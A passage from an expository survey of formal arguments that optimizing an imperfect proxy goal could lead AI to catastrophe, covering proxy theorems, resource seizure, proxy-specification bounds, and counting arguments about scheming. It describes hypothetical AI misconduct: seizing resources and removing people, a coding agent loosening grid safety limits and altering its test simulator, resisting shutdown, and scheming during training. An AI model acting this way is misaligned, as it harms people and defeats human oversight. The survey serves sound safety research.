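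Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition for such losses, which Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint, ignoring the lower bounds, and reach at least a given level of true utility. For every such level, this set must include its own boundary and not stretch to infinity in any direction. They proved that Compactness holds if and only if optimizing any proxy of this kind can push true utility below any given level, provided that the lower bound of a feature the proxy omits is low enough. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −10, the optimizer would gain only another 0.07 of x while true utility dropped to about −5.7.

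The proviso weakens the result because the lower bound may not be low. In Neth's example, the world ends up better than its starting point of (2, 2) because y cannot go below zero.

Compactness also excludes every utility function that is bounded below, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than some floor, then every feasible state is at or above that floor. Features can be reduced without limit while the state stays feasible, so this set of states is unbounded and Compactness fails. Someone who thinks a lifeless universe has a value of zero, and that nothing could be worse, has a utility function of this kind. Neth points out that squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The optimizer does the same things and people regret them just as much, but Compactness no longer holds.

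Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state where true utility is as high as resources allow, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. Together with the theorem, this implies that maximizing the proxy never produces the best possible world. The conclusion is modest, since a world can fall short of the best and still improve on today's. Minimal Balance holds in the example whether the world starts at (3, 3) or at (2, 2).

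Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned feature is now above its minimum, and that the present state is better than every state that the available resources allow in which this feature is minimized. If both hold, the optimizer will eventually leave the world worse off than it found it. The condition needs only an ordering of states. It holds at (3, 3), where the present state has a value of 6 and the best state without any y has a value of 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

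If the feature is human survival, Actual Balance amounts to the judgement that no world without people could be better than this one. Many people would accept that, though someone who expected a superb civilization of machines to follow us might not. The condition concerns only how bad extinction would be. To predict extinction, we need the theorem, and the real world must resemble the model closely enough for the theorem to apply.

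### An agent that takes from regions it ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which the agent has to go and get its resources. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action in each region. Some actions require resources and some produce them, where a resource could be energy, matter or a piece of technology. The agent's utility is a sum with one term per region:

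U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there. Only the final state of the universe counts, and the agent always finds the best strategy its resources allow.

Having more resources never hurts such an agent, since it can leave them unused. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that returns whatever resources it borrows and produces something new. Building solar panels is an example, because they take energy to make but later return it. Every optimal strategy takes resources from a region the agent is indifferent to if a cheap lunch there would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without that region's resources. The same holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere exceeds the greatest difference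 that events in the region could make to its utility.

They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with four 0s and is indifferent to another four-bit region, where the humans live. Using only its own region, it would have to burn two bits to change the other two into 1s. If it burns the humans' four bits instead, it gets enough energy to change all four of its own bits into 1s.

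The humans may not be safe even if the agent does care about their region. It will then turn the bits there into 1s or burn them, leaving at most one 0, whatever arrangement the humans preferred. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that a real agent of this type would be unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because those preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's own, and because the agent steers the world to an extreme. The argument therefore avoids the independence assumption only for agents that are indifferent to the human region.

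Several writers had argued that powerful AI systems would trade with people or ignore them. The model allows for both, but only while trading brings in more than seizing resources would, or while seizing them takes more resources than it yields. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, includes the condition that the usefulness of the resources must outweigh that of the resources spent extracting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it would be hard to show that Earth doesn't meet this condition, given the energy stored in its biosphere.

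Soares later recalled an estimate, though, that burning the biosphere would yield only about ten days' worth of sunlight, once. In the model, even this small gain is decisive. The agent acts in every region at every step, so dismantling Earth never takes effort away from mining asteroids, and delay carries no penalty because only the final state matters. A system with limited attention would have to consider whether the same effort would yield more elsewhere.

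The theorem's conclusion is also narrower than the discussion around it. The theorem shows that the agent takes some resource from the region, and a row of solar panels in an empty desert would meet that condition. In the Bit Universe, the agent burns nearly everything because each bit is equally easy to burn and equally useful.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can maximize utility perfectly, that physical regions have no sharp boundaries, and that their model places the agent outside the world it acts on. They still expect a system that only approximates a maximizer to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how. A commenter under the LessWrong post *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* similarly expects the result to hold across a wide range of changes to the model, but asks for more work on how sensitive it is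 to them.

### From depletion to extinction

These models imply human extinction only if keeping people alive uses resources that the optimizer could put toward its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this by having every feature draw on the same limited resources. The assumption is plausible for farmland, which could hold solar panels, and for a mild climate, since large amounts of computing and manufacturing produce waste heat. But people also run the mines, power stations and chip factories on which any AI now depends. As long as that remains true, having fewer people would set back the optimizer's goal, so it would not benefit from the swap that the proof relies on. This protection ends if machines can do the same work with fewer resources, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

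Features may also be hard to separate in practice. An optimizer chooses actions rather than states, and one action usually changes many things at once. A government that maximized only national income would probably keep its citizens fairly healthy, because sick people produce less. Neth replies that such correlations are fragile. The theorem applies even when true utility depends only on x and the proxy only on y, so a link between the two that holds in ordinary conditions doesn't protect x once an optimizer finds a way to trade it for y. Neth accepts that events outside the optimizer's control might stop it from minimizing everything it ignores, but considers it unwise to rely on this.

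The lower bound also has to be low enough to be fatal. Food or breathable air need not run out entirely, since people would die once either fell below what they need. But the bound is fatal only if the optimizer has enough control over food, air or temperature to make survival impossible. A recommendation system may reduce the diversity of a news feed to nothing and make its users miserable, but if it can only rank posts, the worst it can do to their well-being is probably far from killing them all. The theorem would apply in full to such a system without predicting extinction.

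People could also try to raise the bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimizer has to keep every unmentioned feature at its present level, and the proxy otherwise matches true utility, then any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. But people would have to protect many features that they can't list.

Finally, the theorem describes where optimization ends, and Neth stresses that it implies nothing about how quickly the world gets there. In the table, true utility stays at or above its starting value until the optimizer has achieved four fifths of the possible gain in x. If people needed y to be at least 1 to survive, they would die only after about 94% of the gain. They would survive if the optimizer stopped before then. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a theorem implying that, under fairly general conditions, there is at most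 one such turning point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider stopping the optimizer at regular intervals to give it a new proxy. This fails with the worst possible optimizer, which could destroy a great deal of a feature the proxy leaves out for a negligible gain, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. If the optimizer wastes nothing, people can guarantee improvement for a while by choosing a proxy made of the features that currently matter most per unit of resources, but they have to replace it before the world changes too much. Neth objects that this requires measuring the features that people used a proxy to avoid measuring. Neth finds it more plausible to stop the optimizer whenever things seem to be getting worse, though the damage may be delayed or hard to notice, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

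A modest goal might seem to remove the need for any of this. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI that is supposed to keep widget production v at 15, when conventional methods yield 10, efficient ones 15 and taking over the world 10⁶⁰. Let its utility be −(v − 15)². The average utility of a policy is then

−Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²

where E(v) is average production and Var(v) is the variance, which measures how widely production fluctuates around that average. Ordinary efficient production takes care of the second term. But random events keep disturbing output, so the AI can always do better by reducing the variance, for instance by building spare capacity, seizing control of its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. Unlike a goal of making as many widgets as possible, though, this one has a ceiling. Once average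 production is 15, perfect control can add no more than the variance that remains, so even a small penalty for disruption could outweigh the benefit.

Designers could instead add the missing features to the proxy. The theorem does not apply to a proxy that includes every feature, even if some have the wrong weight. In Neth's example, giving y only a tenth of its true weight would leave y at about 0.86 instead of 0. But *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes from a different model that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers use an astronomical number of bits to specify the proxy.

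## The case from the accuracy a safe target would need

The theorems about scarce resources concern proxies that leave something out entirely. A designer might instead try to convey everything people value, at least roughly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy calculate how many bits of detail a proxy would need before a very strong optimizer could safely pursue it. The danger in their model comes from how little a short description of human values can specify about a vast outcome space, not from competition for matter or energy.

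### Acting blindly and optimizing blindly

In the model, the designer has a true utility that gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The agent then learns the probability of every outcome under every policy it could follow, and adopts the policy with the highest average proxy score.

Marklund and colleagues judge the result against two baselines. One, which they call the contemporary value, is the best average value a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. In their example, an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, and the robot falls over and lies there. It accomplishes nothing, but it is also too incompetent to do much damage.

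The other baseline, the primordial value, belongs to an agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximizes an objective unrelated to anything the designer wants. Suppose the robot is superintelligent and an untrained network scores the images from its camera. The robot would do all it could to produce the highest-scoring images, perhaps by rearranging the world into something nobody would recognize. Marklund and colleagues take the primordial value to be close to zero because they assume that the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing. This assumption closely resembles Arbital's claim about randomly drawn goals.

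The paper defines a catastrophe as average performance below a safety threshold that lies between the two baselines, so an outcome can count as one even if nobody dies. In the main example, an electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid, and the proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

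### The number of bits

The attainability of an outcome is the probability that an agent could bring it about if it knew its environment and tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on the information in any proxy that keeps average performance at or above the safety threshold:

I ≥ D(t ‖ q) / p

Here I is the mutual information between the proxy and the true utility, which is the number of bits the proxy contains about what the designer values. Any rulebook or data set of fixed length from which the agent builds its proxy must be at least that many bits long. The number p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and t is the safety threshold. The number q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results that an arbitrary objective produces. The extra half allows for outcomes with negative value, and it can be dropped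 if there are none. D is the divergence factor:

D(t ‖ q) = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

With a safety threshold of 0.5 and q at 0.001, the divergence factor is about 4 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, a safe proxy must contain at least 4 million bits or so about the designer's values, which is half a megabyte, or roughly the text of a novel. If the limit is one in a trillion, the minimum is about half a terabyte, or a million novels. The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit, so everyone alive would have to answer about 500 questions to convey that much.

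The rarity of good outcomes, which counting arguments emphasize, has little effect on these figures. Lowering q by a factor of a million, from one in a thousand to one in a billion, raises the divergence factor only from 4 bits to 14, whereas lowering the attainability by the same factor multiplies the whole requirement by a million.

### Why the requirement multiplies

Marklund and colleagues first prove the result for a toy problem in which every outcome is either safe (value 1) or unsafe (value 0). Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, all independently.

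We can generate the same pattern of attainable outcomes by sorting all outcomes at random into a million groups and then choosing one group at random to be the attainable one. The designer must fix the proxy before learning which group was chosen. Once the agent learns which group it is, it picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. The proxy therefore determines a million picks in advance, one for each group that might be chosen.

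A proxy that contained no information about the designer's values would make each pick safe with probability 0.001. Raising that probability to 0.5 for one group takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.001), or about 4 bits, of information about the outcomes in that group. Because the outcomes' values are independent, information about one group provides no information about any other, so a million groups need about 4 million bits.

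The designer can't save bits by guaranteeing safe picks in some groups and ignoring the rest. Guaranteeing a safe pick takes about 10 bits, the information needed to single out one outcome in a thousand. Doing this for half the groups would take an average of about 5 bits per group, more than the 4 bits needed to make every pick safe half the time. The general proof uses the proxy's ranking of all outcomes instead of groups, but the requirement multiplies for the same reason.

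### The terabyte illustration

Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger numbers for the coding agent. An outcome in this example is a whole record of future prompts, incoming data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan that lists perhaps millions or billions of them, which would take millions or billions of terabytes in total.

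This doesn't follow from the theorem. The divergence factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are and has no direct connection to how long it takes to describe one completely. It would reach terabytes only if safety depended on terabytes of detail. In the sixty-switch world, describing a state completely takes 60 bits, but specifying that humans survive takes only 20, because the other forty switches can be in any position. With a threshold of 0.5, the divergence factor would be about 9 bits. Similarly, a record of a power grid's operation might fill a terabyte, while very little of it affects whether the lights stay on.

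The contingency plan suggests attainabilities between one in a million and one in a billion. With those values and a divergence factor of 4 bits, the theorem requires between half a megabyte and half a gigabyte. The illustration's figure is about two trillion times as large.

One could reply that the attainability of an exact record must be far below one in a billion. If the record includes forty events that the agent can't influence, each as unpredictable as a coin flip, no policy can produce a given record with a probability above about one in a trillion. With a hundred such events, the requirement would exceed any amount of data that people could ever store. But this reply relies heavily on the theorem's assumption that every record has its own independent value. Under that assumption, if two records differ only in whether a customer in another town sent an email at noon, the designer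 can learn nothing about the value of one from the value of the other. The huge data requirement would come more from that assumption than from any difficulty in describing what people want.

### Where the independence assumption returns

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that these values are also independent of which outcomes are attainable. The second assumption means that knowing which outcomes an agent could bring about gives no information about which of them are good.

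Together, these assumptions make the four-step argument's independence assumption hold for an arbitrary objective. An agent pursuing such an objective produces an outcome that is, on average, exactly as valuable as one picked without regard to what anyone wants. The theorem then quantifies, in bits, what doing better would require.

In the model, the present world can be good even though good outcomes are rare and attainability is unrelated to value. An uninformed policy can do better than an arbitrary objective because of how the toy problem pairs policies with outcomes. Marklund and colleagues stipulate that most policies may be safe even though few outcomes are, and that safe policies lead to safe outcomes. The evidence that ordinary behaviour is safe therefore lies in which policies lead to which outcomes, and a proxy that is fixed in advance and scores only outcomes cannot use it.

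A real designer knows a lot about the environment. People already live in a world with breathable air, and they value many of its features partly because they evolved and grew up with them. A request to keep the air as it is therefore conveys information about both what is attainable and what is good. The model rules this out by assuming that the proxy contains no information about the environment apart from what it reveals about the designer's values. This assumption accounts for the whole multiplier in the toy problem. If the designer knew which of the million groups was attainable, the theorem's reasoning would require about 4 bits instead of 4 million.

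### When similar outcomes have similar value

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption that every outcome has its own independent value. It divides the outcome space into cells that the agent knows about, and all outcomes within a cell are equally good. The values of different cells remain independent of one another and of what is attainable. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. An agent attains a cell by bringing about any outcome in it, so p can be much larger.

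Marklund and colleagues doubt that this helps much. They consider a world without randomness in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then as attainable as any outcome in it, so the requirement doesn't shrink at all. They justify treating the outcomes in a cell alike by saying that similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable.

The conclusion depends heavily on that premise. If each outcome in a cell instead had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a cell of a thousand outcomes would have an attainability of about one in a thousand, and the requirement would fall from 4 million bits to about 4,000. For a cell of a million outcomes, the attainability would be about 63% and the requirement about 6 bits.

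Real outcomes probably fall between these extremes. If people judged outcomes only by broad features, such as whether humanity survives, the cells would be enormous. A capable agent could almost certainly bring about some outcome in which people survive, so the bound would shrink to a few bits. The bound remains large if people's values divide the world into many small cells and the agent can reach only a few of them. Under Theorem 2, the bound therefore depends on how finely human values divide the outcome space rather than on the size of that space. Specifying human survival probably requires a much coarser division than specifying a future that people would consider ideal.

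### A weak push in a roughly right direction

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a very uninformative proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that starts from the policies that look best without any information and shifts towards those with higher proxy scores. With P₀ as the starting distribution over policies, the new distribution is

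P(π) ∝ P₀(π) × e^(λs(π))

where s(π) is the average proxy score of policy π and λ is the strength of optimization. At λ = 0, the agent simply keeps its starting distribution. As λ grows, the highest-scoring policies crowd out the others.

The theorem assumes that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite, and that there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. Under these assumptions, some proxy and some positive λ give average performance above the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can send. The proof uses a proxy that combines a weak copy of the true utility with much stronger random noise. At λ = 0, true performance rises with λ at a rate proportional to the variance in true value among the starting policies, so a small enough positive λ improves performance if those policies differ at all.

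The gain may be tiny, because Theorem 3 puts no lower limit on its size. The theorem also gives no method for finding the right λ. It does show that a proxy too crude for unlimited optimization can still be useful, which matters for proposals that limit how hard an AI system optimizes.

Marklund and colleagues also point to feedback during use. The bound in Theorem 1 applies to a proxy fixed before the agent learns about its environment, whereas a real agent could ask about outcomes as it discovers they are attainable. In the toy problem, suppose the agent first found out which group was attainable and then asked the designer about that group's outcomes one at a time. It would have an even chance of finding a safe one after about 700 answers. This works only if the agent asks before it acts and people can recognize a safe outcome from its description.

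### Catastrophic proxies that pass a test

Theorem 1 averages over everything the designer might value. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) instead take the true utility as given and ask whether a proxy could pass a strict accuracy test and still be disastrous to optimize. They work at Dovetail, the group whose definition of optimization appeared earlier.

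Cross and colleagues model an optimizer as something that changes the probabilities of the possible states. At zero strength, it leaves the default distribution unchanged. As its strength k increases, the average proxy score never falls, and nearly all the probability eventually moves to states with proxy scores close to the maximum. They call a proxy catastrophic if every such optimizer eventually drives average true utility to its lowest possible level, starting from any default distribution that gives every state some chance of occurring. They also define partial catastrophes, in which average true utility ends up at or below some chosen level.

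The first framework has a finite number of states, and both the true utility and the proxy give each state a value from 0 to 1. The test limits the share of states on which the two disagree. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows disagreement on even one state. The proxy can match human values everywhere except in the worst state, which it scores 1.

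Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction. An agent controls two switches, which determine whether each train goes straight or turns. People assign a value of 0.9 to the state in which both go straight, and 0.7 and 0.4 to the two states in which only one turns. If both turn, they crash, and people value that state at 0. A proxy that matches these values except for scoring the crash at 1 is wrong about only one of the four states.

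How soon this error matters depends on the default distribution. One optimizer that fits the definition multiplies each state's default probability by e^(kg), where g is its proxy score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The table gives the average true utility at the junction for two default distributions.

| Strength k | All four states equally likely by default | Crash has a one-in-a-million default probability, the rest equally likely |
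|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 127 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If crashes are rare by default, optimization at first does what people want, because it mostly moves probability to the state in which both trains go straight. A crash becomes the most likely outcome only when the optimizer is strong enough to overcome the crash's low default probability. The theorem concerns the limit as the optimizer's strength grows without bound, where the default distribution no longer matters.

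If people consider some states perfect and their values include at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if the test allows it to be wrong about every perfect state and one more. A proxy that gave even one perfect state the correct score of 1 would not meet the definition of catastrophic, because some optimizer could settle there. At the junction, if people valued the state with both trains going straight at 1, the proxy would have to be wrong about two of the four states.

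The accuracy a safe proxy needs therefore depends on the share of states that are perfect. In the sixty-switch world, suppose that people consider every state in which they survive perfect. A catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about all of those states, which make up about one in a million of the total. A test that allowed more disagreement than that could pass a proxy that was wrong about every state in which people survive. Because the test samples states uniformly, a billion random states would include only about 950 with humans alive, so a low overall error rate would be poor evidence about the states people care about most.

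### A spike in the worst place

The second framework lets testers sample states from any probability density, including one concentrated on realistic situations. States are now points in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, which could represent the positions of atoms in a box. The true utility and the proxy both vary continuously, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The proxy passes if, under the chosen density, the probability that it differs from the true utility by more than a tolerance α is less than β.

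Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small α and β are. To build one, they start with the true utility and trim its highest and lowest values by less than the tolerance. They then add a spike that reaches 1 at the worst possible state, and a dip to 0 elsewhere so that the proxy still covers the full range. After the trimming, the tip of the spike is the only point with a score of 1. They make the spike and the dip narrow enough to keep the chance of sampling either one below β.

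If the testers checked only the worst state, optimizing a proxy could no longer drive true utility all the way to 0, but it could still drive true utility to any level above 0 if the proxy's spike were right next to that state.

A very narrow spike is also hard for an optimizer to reach. In a one-dimensional world sampled uniformly, with α at 0.1 and β at 0.001, the trimmed proxy reaches 0.95 away from the spike, and only the central part of the spike scores higher. That part occupies about one state in 38,000, so reaching it takes about 15 bits of optimization power. The same construction in ten dimensions takes about 53 bits. An optimizer that never reaches the center of the spike can still do well by human standards, because the proxy closely matches the true utility almost everywhere else.

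### Every attribute included, at the wrong exchange rate

The third framework assumes the designer has a better proxy. As in the theorem about omitted features, true utility rises with each of a list of attributes, but here the proxy must also rise with every one of them, though possibly at different rates.

Whether such a proxy can lead to disaster depends on which combinations of attributes are feasible. Cross and colleagues consider the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible combinations in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. If the feasible combinations are bounded, such a proxy can drive average true utility to a given level or below exactly when some point on the frontier has true utility that low. They prove this by constructing a proxy for any point on the frontier that rises with every attribute and scores that point highest.

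In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the proxy puts too much weight on quantity, the system may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Neth's example of happiness and beauty, where true utility is x + y, shows how wrong a proxy's weights must be for optimization to eliminate a feature. If the proxy is x plus at most one nineteenth of y, the optimizer reduces y to zero, and true utility is about 4.25, the same as if the proxy had left y out. But no point on the frontier has lower true utility than this, so optimizing a proxy that gives both features positive weight can't produce a worse result.

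A complete catastrophe requires a more unusual set of possibilities. The worst feasible combination must lie on the frontier, so that even there nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural". But a partial catastrophe could still mean extinction if the attributes include the number of people alive. The frontier would only have to contain a state without people, for instance because using all the available energy for something else would produce more of it than any populated world could.

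Cross and colleagues stress that these results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values, and they describe the spiked proxy as unnatural. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a distribution over proxies, and a simplicity prior can make that probability almost anything, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity. The theorems do undermine any guarantee that a proxy that passes the test is safe to optimize without limit, but someone who already regarded such tests as evidence rather than proof would have less reason to change their mind.

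### A small error on every policy

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes a simple bound in its analysis of accidental catastrophes. If the proxy's average score for every available policy is within e of that policy's true average value, on a common scale, then an agent that maximizes the proxy loses at most 2e in true average value compared with the best available policy. This seems to contradict the idea that slightly wrong values are disastrous.

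The proof takes one line. Let h be the truly best policy and s the one with the highest proxy score, and write G for true value and Ĝ for the proxy:

G(h) ≤ Ĝ(h) + e ≤ Ĝ(s) + e ≤ G(s) + 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because s has the highest proxy score. The bound does not include the size of the outcome space. It also does not include the agent's strength, because the proof already assumes perfect optimization.

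The required accuracy is modest. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, no outcome is worth more than 1, and the best policy achieves a value of 1. If e is 0.01, the agent's policy is worth at least 0.98, so the probability of extinction is at most 2%. Even with errors as large as 0.4 on every policy, the agent would not choose certain extinction. At the railway junction, no proxy with all its scores within 0.44 of the human values could score the crash above letting both trains go straight. The catastrophic proxy does so only because its score for the crash is off by 1.0.

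Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove a version for agents that collect utility over time. If the utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and each step has γ times the weight of the one before, where γ is the discount factor, the most the agent can collect is 1/(1 − γ). With an error of at most e per step, it loses at most 2e/(1 − γ), which is again a fraction 2e of the maximum. For example, if γ is 0.99 and e is 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 of a possible 100. They also show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

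The loss stays within this limit even if the agent can rewrite its own code, because a perfect optimizer has no reason to adopt a utility function that it currently considers worse. But Tětek and colleagues show that if a self-modifying agent makes small mistakes in choosing its actions, those mistakes can compound exponentially in the worst case.

So a safe proxy can be fairly inaccurate, as long as it is never badly wrong about any policy the agent could choose. That is very hard to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish an error that looks small on tested examples from one known to stay within a limit across all policies. The bound applies only to the second kind, and optimization tends to lead an agent to policies that nobody has tested. They add that the bound gives no protection if the standard of true value omits something critical.

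Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study this problem for proxies learned from data. They trace it mainly to the way optimization changes which situations the agent encounters. A situation that makes up one in a million of the test cases adds only a millionth to the average error even if the proxy is completely wrong about it, yet an optimized agent may seek it out every time. They prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a small loss, but that no fixed level of error rules out a large loss in every case.

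This fits the first two frameworks of Cross and colleagues. In a finite world, testers can in principle make the allowed error smaller than the share of a single state. A continuous world has no smallest region, so whatever limit testers set, a proxy can still have a large error in a region small enough to keep the overall error within that limit.

Some errors are also systematic. People often value a situation for what it is likely to lead to, as they might value having savings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which a standard method for learning from human choices confuses this kind of value with the value of things people want for their own sake. An agent that maximizes the learned objective then performs very badly, even if the confusion is slight. Since the 2e bound is a theorem, a slight confusion of this kind must be able to produce a large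 error on some policies, relative to what is at stake.

Avoiding a large loss doesn't require accuracy in both directions. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a more refined bound on the loss, with two parts. The first is small as long as there is at least one good option that the proxy does not seriously underrate. The second is the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any option. A single large overestimate can therefore cause a large loss, while the proxy can underrate nearly everything else without doing harm.

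At the junction, a cautious proxy could give the state with both trains going straight its correct score of 0.9 and every other state a score of 0. It would underrate one of those other states by 0.7, but the agent would still make the best choice. More generally, a designer could give low scores to any plan whose consequences people don't understand. But the agent would then also reject good plans that nobody understands. Marklund and colleagues point out that much of the appeal of a superintelligent system is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer.

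## The case that counting possibilities shows nothing

Cross and colleagues proved that catastrophic proxies exist, but left open how likely training is to produce one. Counting arguments fill such gaps by treating the share of possibilities that are bad as the chance of a bad result. Critics reply that the share can't be used this way when the process favors some possibilities over others. If a bag holds 999 black marbles and one white one, a blindfolded person has one chance in a thousand of drawing the white marble, but someone who can see the marbles and wants the white one will get it every time.

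The principle of indifference is that we should assign equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Each face of a die gets one chance in six, and every state in the sixty-switch world gets the same chance as any other. This turns a share of the possible states into a probability. The critics deny that ignorance alone can justify these probabilities.

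### One chord, three probabilities

In the nineteenth century, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised the best-known puzzle about the principle. He imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. He then asked how likely a random chord, meaning a straight line that joins two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

One method is to pick both endpoints of the chord at random on the circle. The triangle can be turned so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. Its corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint lands on the arc opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.

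Another method uses the chord's distance from the centre. With a radius of 1, a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. If every distance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. But we could instead pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The chord is then longer than a side only if its midpoint falls inside a central circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

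The three answers are fairly close, but they differ by a larger factor when the target is smaller. The last column of the table gives the chance that the chord passes within 0.001 radii of the centre.

| What is equally likely | Chord longer than a side | Chord almost through the centre |
|--|--|--|
| Every pair of endpoints | 1/3 | About 1 in 1,571 |
| Every distance from the centre | 1/2 | 1 in 1,000 |
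| Every midpoint in the disc | 1/4 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Someone who knows only that the chord is random has no reason to prefer one row to another. The question has no answer until we know how the chord is drawn, for instance by spinning a pointer twice or throwing a dart at the disc.

Counts of possible AI systems face the same difficulty. We can describe a future system by its goal, its program or the numbers inside its neural network, and an even spread over one of these is usually uneven over the others. A defender can reply that friendly goals occupy a tiny share under almost any of these descriptions. Critics object that this reply gives each description equal weight, and so relies on indifference again. The reply still has some force, since chords that nearly cross the centre are rare in all three rows. But a defender has to show that friendly goals stay rare when the weights reflect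 how developers actually train AI systems, which an even spread over goals doesn't show.

### The argument that AI systems will scheme

The fullest recent counting argument, in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), is about goals. Carlsmith asks whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that performs well in training so that it can later gain power for a goal of its own.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during a ten-minute session. An AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It has to want coins in that session, the reward itself, or something that closely tracks the coins. A schemer could want as many paperclips, staples or happy beings as possible over all time, because each of those goals gives it a reason to collect coins now and pursue the goal later. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward and,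 other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

The counting argument for scheming refines the familiar worry that good goals are a small fraction of possible goals. Carlsmith notes that the simple form of that worry ignores how strongly developers select among the possibilities. By the same logic, nobody could build a car, since most arrangements of car parts are not cars. The scheming argument grants that training will find an AI that earns high reward, but claims that most such AIs are schemers.

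Carlsmith doesn't fully accept the strict version, because training may favour one kind of AI over another. Suppose 2^100 goals led to scheming for every goal that didn't. If each step of training could halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps would overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith made up the ratio, and the steps would help only if something in training favoured non-schemers, since both kinds earn high reward. Training might favour non-schemers because scheming takes extra reasoning, which uses capacity that could otherwise go into earning reward.

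Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He calls this version unprincipled but finds it persuasive.

### A parody about memorizing

Belrose and Pope (2024) attack both versions with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network that handles new examples correctly has to follow a fairly specific rule for turning inputs into outputs. A network that has only memorized its training examples can do anything with new ones. There are therefore far more memorizers, and by the same reasoning training should almost always produce one.

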